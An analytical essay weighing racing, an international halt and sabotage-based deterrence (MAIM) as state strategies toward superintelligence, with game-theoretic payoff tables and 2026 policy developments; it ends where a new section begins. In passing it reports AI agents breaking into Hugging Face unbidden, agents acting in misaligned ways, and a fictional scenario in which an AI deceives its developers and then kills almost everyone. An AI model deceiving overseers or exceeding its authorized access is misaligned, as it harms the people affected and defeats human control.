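# Race, halt or deter: the choice of strategy for superintelligence

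## The choice states face and the premises behind it

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but some of the world's most powerful companies are trying to build one, and governments increasingly treat the outcome as a matter of national security. Each state has to decide what to do in the meantime, knowing its rivals face the same decision.

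Some advocates want the United States to race to build superintelligence first and hold a lead that no rival can close. Others want an internationally agreed and enforced halt to development towards superintelligence. A third camp wants states to deter one another by threatening to disable any project that seems about to give its owner dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

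Much of the literature discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. That is a lower threshold than superintelligence, but most of the strategic arguments apply to both because they depend on how much power the system gives its owner.

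### What most advocates agree on

Supporters of the different strategies agree on many premises, beginning with how fast AI could advance. Companies already use AI to help with AI research. Intelligence recursion is the further stage at which AI systems do all of that research themselves, each generation building the next. Progress could then jump, and a lead of a few months would represent far more progress than it does now. If recursion made progress ten times faster, a state that started six months before its rival would gain what would have taken five years at the earlier pace.

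It is unclear whether a five-year lead is enough to dominate a nuclear power. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to dominate all its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state has, say, a cyberweapon that can wreck a rival's infrastructure, but the rival can still respond with nuclear weapons. For a decisive advantage, AI would have to remove the rival's ability to retaliate, perhaps with sensors that find every submarine and mobile launcher, or with a missile defense that stops any remaining missiles. Nobody knows whether such systems are feasible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, think it questionable that the winner could completely dominate the losers.

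States also have trouble believing each other. A government may sincerely promise never to use superintelligence against other countries, but no authority above states can hold it, or its successors, to the promise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, acknowledge that AI may never shift the balance of power dramatically, but argue that adversaries may still take extreme preventive action if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat. They argue that the United States could lower that risk by demonstrating that it would not use AI to threaten other nations' survival. Any pact faces the same problem. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, so she wants shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in place of trust.

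A racing state also risks loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Many supporters of racing grant that this risk is substantial, but its size is very uncertain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite survey data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They settle on 15% as the risk for a racing state, but acknowledge significant uncertainty in the studies behind that figure.

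### How near is intelligence recursion?

Much evidence on the speed of AI progress appeared in 2026, and it is mixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original plot. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot for METR with tasks that take humans far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

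Earlier the same month, METR had published a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the gain. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly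 be interpreted in several ways. A doubled pace with human researchers still involved is also some way short of recursive self-improvement.

The case for a slower path is that AI may be slow to acquire research judgment. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. There is no such check for choosing a promising research direction, which AI would have to do well for full recursion. Newsroom America reports from METR's November update that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's measurements on real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

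Those ratios may be less damaging to the fast view than they seem. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace of METR's original plot. But this assumes that real-world horizons grow as quickly as benchmark ones, and Naam finds that between June and October OpenAI's real-world horizons grew much more slowly than the extrapolations.

Commentators disagree widely about how close superintelligence is. Naam treats the gap between benchmarks and real work as evidence against forecasts that it is imminent. Mowshowitz thinks time is running out, but allows that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could still appear, or the companies could choose to stop.

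### Why racing can be dangerous for everyone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early formal model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. Teams value their own success at 1 and disaster at 0, and the greater the enmity between them, the less they value a rival's success. Extra rivals raise the danger because a team's own carelessness adds to the risk only if that team wins. With five teams instead of two, each wins less often, so cutting safety adds less to the risk it faces, while the gain in speed stays the same. With full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, if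 no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front, and the two-team figure rises to 67%. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, adding teams can make disaster less likely.

That result is awkward for both a halt and deterrence, which require states to watch each other's projects closely. But the teams in the model cannot threaten one another or make an enforceable agreement to stop.

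A simpler game with two states, using illustrative numbers, shows where the strategies differ. Each state either restrains itself or races. If both restrain themselves, each gets 0. If only one races, control fails with probability *p* and both lose 1,000; otherwise the racer gains 100 and its rival loses 100. If both race, control fails with probability *q* and both lose 1,000; otherwise each is equally likely to gain or lose 100, which averages to zero. The expected payoffs are therefore 100 − 1,100*p* for a lone racer, −100 − 900*p* for its rival, and −1,000*q* for each state when both race.

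| | *p* = 5%, *q* = 8% | *p* = 20%, *q* = 25% | *p* = 20%, *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | +45 | −120 | −120 |
| Restraining while the rival races | −145 | −280 | −280 |
| Both racing, each | −80 | −250 | −300 |
| Best reply to a rival that restrains | Race | Restrain | Restrain |
| Best reply to a rival that races | Race | Race | Restrain |

At the lowest risks, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival doesn't race, a state scores 45 by racing and 0 by not racing. If the rival races, it scores −80 by racing and −145 by not racing. Both states therefore race and end up at −80, when both could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this view to supporters of racing such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General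 Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

With *p* at 20% and *q* at 25%, each state does best by copying its rival. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, and Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think it describes global AI competition better than a race does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so each state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In this example, a state should restrain itself if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 20%. If the risks fall to *p* = 10% and *q* = 15%, the required confidence rises to 80%. Verification, which lets each party to an agreement check that the others comply, can provide that confidence.

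If *q* rises to 30% while *p* stays at 20%, restraint is the better choice even against a rival that races. A state that sees the danger accurately would then hold back without a treaty. Racing alone is the better choice only if *p* is below about 9%, and joining a race already under way is better only if *q* is below 10% plus nine-tenths of *p*. Small differences in risk can therefore change the best choice, and nobody can estimate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence to within five percentage points.

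A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even at high odds of catastrophe, because the whole world shares the danger while only the winner gets the prize, and because states regard defeat as worse. This is a claim about the payoffs. If catastrophe is a loss of 100 for each state instead of 1,000, and so no worse than defeat, racing becomes the better choice against any rival as long as *p* is below 50%. Leaders who think that way would accept risks that would appall most of their citizens.

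Roussel and colleagues reach similar results with a fuller model, in which one state may be stronger and neither is sure of winning. They calculate how bad loss of control must be, relative to the value of a safe win, before pausing is the better choice. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the threshold is about 1.6 times that value if the rival also pauses, and about 8.9 times if it races. Between those figures, a state's best choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to pause. When the uncertainty parameter doubles, the thresholds fall to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, so states that are less sure they can win have more reason to pause. Unlike the symmetrical game, the model also allows for a case in which a cautious leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

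Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two states are closely matched. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce also makes the most sense then, because both powers could obtain transformative AI at about the same time, which would preserve the balance between them. If both claims are true, a truce between closely matched states is more valuable but also harder to keep.

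Much of the disagreement over strategy therefore comes from different views about *p*, *q* and trust. Someone who puts *p* at 2% and expects Beijing to cheat will lean towards racing, while someone who puts it at 30% will lean towards a halt. Deterrence is an attempt to change the payoffs. In the low-risk case, a threat of sabotage removes the gain from racing alone if it lowers a lone racer's expected payoff by more than 45.

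Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The illustrative game supports this when *p* is 20%, but not when *p* is 5% and *q* is 8%, where each state would rather race even if it knew for certain that the other would hold back. Their conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous racing is, which game theory cannot determine. In a companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow for verification and independent audit. If they are right, restraint might survive even at the lower risks, because real states can respond to what they see, while the players in this game move only once. The lone racer's payoff falls from +45 to −80 once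 its rival notices and joins in, so detection removes the reward for cheating if it comes before the cheat has won.

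## Racing for a decisive American lead

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, after OpenAI had fired him. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He expected AGI to then speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

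In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that such systems would quickly produce military power. Billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress is very fast.

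But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Besides the sensors and missile defenses mentioned earlier, Aschenbrenner describes swarms of mouse-sized drones that could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks such technology could probably disarm a nuclear power, but it would have to work almost perfectly, because one surviving submarine can destroy several cities.

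Aschenbrenner didn't expect the United States to keep its lead by default. China could outbuild it. In the decade before the essay, China added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has, and he expected power to limit the largest data centers more than chips would. China could also steal American algorithms, or the trained models themselves, because the labs' security was so weak.

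The lead matters for safety as well as for power. Developers may need to stop for, say, six months in the middle of an intelligence recursion to make sure they can control what they are building. A country can pause that long without losing its lead if it is two years ahead, but not if it is only two months ahead. Aschenbrenner calls such a pause "cashing in" part of the lead, and it is his main answer to the charge that racing is reckless.

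Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty. Cold War arms control left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A freeze on AI would be more like total nuclear disarmament, where a few months of cheating could be decisive. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, in return for nonproliferation and safety rules. He hopes this would also avert a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. But China would have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce when it had the most to fear.

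Aschenbrenner also predicts that the government will take charge. In the abstract of his chapter "The Project", he writes that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the predictions he attached dates to, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. As he expected, models now use far more computing power while working out their answers. He also warned that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a window that closed in June 2026. American companies' most public complaint since his warning has instead been about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs and requires no break-in. The dates he forecast for AGI and a government project have not yet arrived. He expected Washington to tighten security,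 but so far it has made commercial deals and loosened chip controls.

### The entente and American policy

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a milder strategy, an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and slow its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, even its adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain. Aschenbrenner also wants allies and offers to share, but he would make the offer to rivals only when they had nearly lost, whereas Amodei would share from early on to attract members.

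In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They think such language gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

American policy has moved towards racing, but for a goal less ambitious than superintelligence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 relied instead on private companies, which it aimed to help by cutting regulation and speeding up data center construction. President Trump declared that month that America was going to win the AI race, as quoted in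 *Please Don't Win the AI Race*. Katzke and Futerman describe the dominant aim in American politics as a general technological advantage over China. They distinguish this from a race to superintelligence, and a country can pursue such an advantage without joining that race.

The administration has stayed on this course. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence that commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump has also rejected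 calls to work with China on AI safety, despite some progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Chip export controls

The American lead is largest in computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a Forethought analysis, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China but is only a few months ahead in research. Export controls on advanced AI chips, which the United States introduced in 2022, are now the main tool for preserving the computing lead.

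The best evidence that export controls on advanced chips work comes from the companies they restrict. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Liang also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results. A Tencent executive said in 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap in the short term. People who want the controls lifted have a motive to say such things, but Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also finds that a shortage of computing power constrains Chinese labs. Anthropic's *2028 AI Leadership* partly credits the controls for the American lead in computing power and says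 the main task now is to avoid squandering it.

One objection is that the controls may only make AI more expensive for China. Aschenbrenner estimated that a Chinese chip gave two to three times less performance per dollar than Nvidia's equivalent. He thought China could bear the extra cost, because making the chips is only a small part of the cost of a data center. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and lobbied for sales to China, has long argued that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips. The controls also do nothing to stop distillation, which Chinese rivals are using to close the gap quickly, according to Anthropic's complaint in Seth (2026), *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that supporters of the controls never specified what advantage China would gain by reaching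 AGI first.

Nine times the computing power has given America a lead of only a few months. Parrack argues that the advantage will matter more as AI does more of the research, because labs will then also use computing power to run AI researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times faster at equal capability. If that is right, chip controls matter more as recursive self-improvement approaches, and selling chips to China becomes a bigger concession.

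Washington has changed its policy on exporting AI chips to China more than once. The administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to export the more powerful H200 on a case-by-case basis. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export-control bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster. The bureau approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), though the records do not confirm any deliveries.

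Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US government still allows some sales, which it would be very unlikely to do if it shared Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes.

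### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions behind the case for racing, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, even for the state that is winning.

The first danger is that China might attack the American project. If the project threatens to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China has as strong a reason to stop it as the United States has to build it. A limited strike on data centers or chip factories, perhaps with cyberweapons, might look safer than waiting. Supporters of deterrence want to turn this danger into a source of stability. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack and see a problem with each. China might not understand what is at stake, but then there would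 be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large leaves traces in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is close and the safety margin is gone. China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't erase the American lead by stealing the research.

The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every other military could also defeat its owner's. Gaining a decisive advantage would probably also require very fast progress, since rivals could otherwise catch up or interfere. That speed would leave less time to work out how to control the system. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, illustrates this danger but is not evidence for it. In its race ending, an American company finds signs that its AI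 is deceiving it but continues because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone.

The third danger is to democracy at home. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign states, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also make the project rushed and secret, so voters and legislators would have little say in it.

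These arguments work best against Aschenbrenner, who explicitly assumes a decisive advantage. They are weaker against someone who expects AI to give an ordinary economic and military edge, but that person has less reason to race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises this point against Amodei, asking how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

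Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for the assurance game described earlier. In their illustrative version, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because they assume that a state gains so little by racing alone.

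### The reply that rivals will not stop

Supporters of racing answer that China will carry on whatever the United States does. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

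Katzke and Futerman's own example shows why this reply is strong. Suppose the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. It would then choose to build, because building carries a 10% chance of disaster and holding back carries a 20% chance.

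But the example leaves out the danger of attack. If building also brought an 11% chance of an equally disastrous war, the two options would be about equally bad. Even with no danger of attack, an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to below 10% would make restraint the better choice. The reply is therefore strong against stopping alone but much weaker against a halt that both sides can verify. Aschenbrenner thinks cheating would be too easy and too tempting. Whether he is right depends on how soon other states could detect cheating.

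### From racing to pacing

By 2026 many employees of frontier AI companies wanted to slow down. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

On September 12 Amodei took up the cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

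His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
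3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei still wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. In his essay, he also asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

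Leaders of rival companies responded within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop".

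### How much delay the lead can buy

Amodei accepts part of Sacks's point. He writes that the American lead over China will limit how much democracies can slow AI development, because slowing by more than that lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

If the United States would reach some dangerous capability *n* months before China, it can delay by at most *n* months without arriving second. With a six-month lead, it can stop for six months, or work at half speed for twelve if China advances at the United States' earlier full speed. Either way, it gives up six months of progress and ends level with China, with no lead left for a later emergency.

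That is a serious problem for the plan. Amodei says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but if the lead is four months, unilateral pacing provides at most a third of a year. The plan therefore needs export controls and global coordination to lengthen the lead or slow Chinese progress. Theft could reduce the lead to almost nothing, because a stolen model would let China catch up at once. Distillation also shortens the lead, but if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the delay could last longer.

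Parrack thinks that the United States can still pace even after using up its lead in research. An American lab with 3.5 times its rival's computing power could match the rival's speed with about 29% of that power and use the rest for safety and security. The lab wouldn't gain any more months, but it could do far more safety work in each one. The argument depends on the lab keeping its computing advantage, and Parrack considers the possibility that export controls fail or that China pools its computing power when the United States can't.

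### What the companies have done since

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

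Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says the White House accord encourages similar measures across the industry. This is progress on the first step of his plan. The second step has barely started, since the speed limits are still a proposal for Congress to consider.

OpenAI has lost time mainly to setbacks. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed the company by weeks to months, and that it has notified more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents. This suggests to Parrack that pacing could cause little or no overall delay, since a steadier company might avoid such setbacks. If so, some slowing would be in a company's own interest even in a race, and would use up less of the lead than the simple arithmetic implies.

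## Deterrence by threat of sabotage (MAIM)

Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of a Chinese attack as an argument against racing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, tries to use that danger as a deterrent, since a state that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

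### A strategy in three parts

The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced AI chips and the trained parameters of powerful models away from rogue actors such as terrorists. Governments would track where the chips go, and companies would guard the parameters against theft and build safeguards against misuse into their models. Competitiveness means securing the United States' own supply of chips and using AI well in its economy and armed forces.

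Hendrycks told Lawfare that AI that can help make biological weapons would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but would interest a superpower less. Nonproliferation is the answer to that kind of model, while sabotage is for projects that could upset the balance between superpowers, above all an intelligence recursion.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They argue that states can spy on rival projects and attack them, and that a state that feared domination would do so even without a written doctrine. They also recommend MAIM and want states to make it more stable. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* treats this prediction of sabotage separately from the recommendation, because sabotage could be likely without being desirable.

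The responses form an escalation ladder that starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to hostilities beyond AI. Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down. To keep the arrangement stable, states would discuss their redlines and build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also let rivals verify that a data center is running ordinary AI services, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a worried rival could stop them only with missiles.

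That last measure is in tension with nonproliferation, because security that keeps terrorists away from a model's parameters also makes the project harder for a rival government to watch or disrupt. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. The companies would have to be secure enough to stop criminals and terrorists but not the Chinese or American intelligence services, which would be difficult to get right.

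### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side dares to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) traces several proposals, including *Superintelligence Strategy*, back to nuclear strategy. Unlike MAD, which punishes an attack after it has happened, MAIM disables a project before it is finished. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

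A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why the timing matters. In the model, a state that waits survives. A nuclear first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. If it fails, the attacker loses *D* to retaliation, and it loses a fixed amount *I* either way. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize has to exceed 1,020 when π is 50%, and 9,100 when π is 10%.

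Waiting is dangerous for the side that is behind in a race to AGI, because that side will suffer whether the leader succeeds or loses control. It also cannot threaten a second strike, since the winner is assumed to be able to defeat it in every domain. Any deterrent therefore has to work before the race is over.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that MAIM lacks most of the features that made MAD effective, including an attack that everyone can see coming, a clear culprit and a response that is almost certain to get through. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are standards for retaliation, which MAIM doesn't depend on. They are right that a state that acts first doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, but it still has to recognize a dominance bid in time and sabotage it successfully.

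They also say that the victim doesn't need to know who sabotaged it, because the prospect of sabotage is discouraging no matter who is responsible. That is true of the losses sabotage causes. But elsewhere in the same essay they describe early attacks as messages to a rival that it has crossed a line, and such a message is not much use if the rival can't tell who sent it.

### When the threat of sabotage is enough

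In the low-risk version of the two-state game, with a 5% chance of losing control, racing against a restrained rival has a payoff of +45, compared with 0 for holding back. Suppose the rival now tries to sabotage the racer and succeeds with probability *s*, leaving the racer with a payoff of −20 from wrecked hardware and wasted work. The expected payoff from racing is then 45(1 − *s*) − 20*s*, which stays positive until *s* reaches about 69%.

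The success rate needed to deter a racer depends on how much sabotage hurts and on how dangerous the racer thinks its own project is:

| Cost of sabotage to the racer | Success rate needed if the racer sees a 5% risk of losing control | Success rate needed if it sees a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 69% | 80% |
| 100 | 31% | 44% |
| 500 | 8% | 13% |

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, think the real situation is close to the top row. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that halting would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because a state loses its AI program either way. If so, the state might as well race and hope the sabotage fails.

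David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt, makes a similar objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it, and a delay is a weak deterrent when the prize may be world domination. Developers can restore the last good copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. In the game, if each sabotage attempt has a 60% chance of success, a racer that rebuilds after every attack has a 78% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts.

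Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a good answer to the claim that sabotage adds no cost. If protection costs the racer 10 before it starts, racing stops being worthwhile when sabotage has a 78% chance of success, even if the sabotage itself costs the racer nothing extra. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed, which is why the racer would pay for it. The reply makes a good case that MAIM could slow a determined state. The stronger claim that MAIM would deter one rests on their belief that no state would continue in the face of such a robust response.

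### Redlines that are vague or come too late

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes intelligence recursion as a redline. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as a state could respond, since a system that can do all AI research by itself may be close to producing a decisive advantage. It is also hard to say when a project has crossed the redline. AI does a little more of the research each month, and a state could move towards full recursion in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, so even a project that isn't aimed at recursion may bring a country closer to the redline.

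The events of 2026 strengthen this objection. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic began while humans were still doing part of the research, so there may be no particular day on which a rival could say that recursion had begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that deterrence doesn't need exact redlines anyway. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly says that Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

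This reply rebuts the claim that a vague redline can't deter. It is less convincing against the objection that recursion is too late a redline, because a government notices a blackout or a jet in its airspace at once but may learn of a recursion only after months of spying. Hendrycks and Khoja add that inspections could support earlier redlines if recursion proved too late. Abecassis wants something close to this, with the line drawn at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers.

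### Whether outsiders can detect a dominance bid

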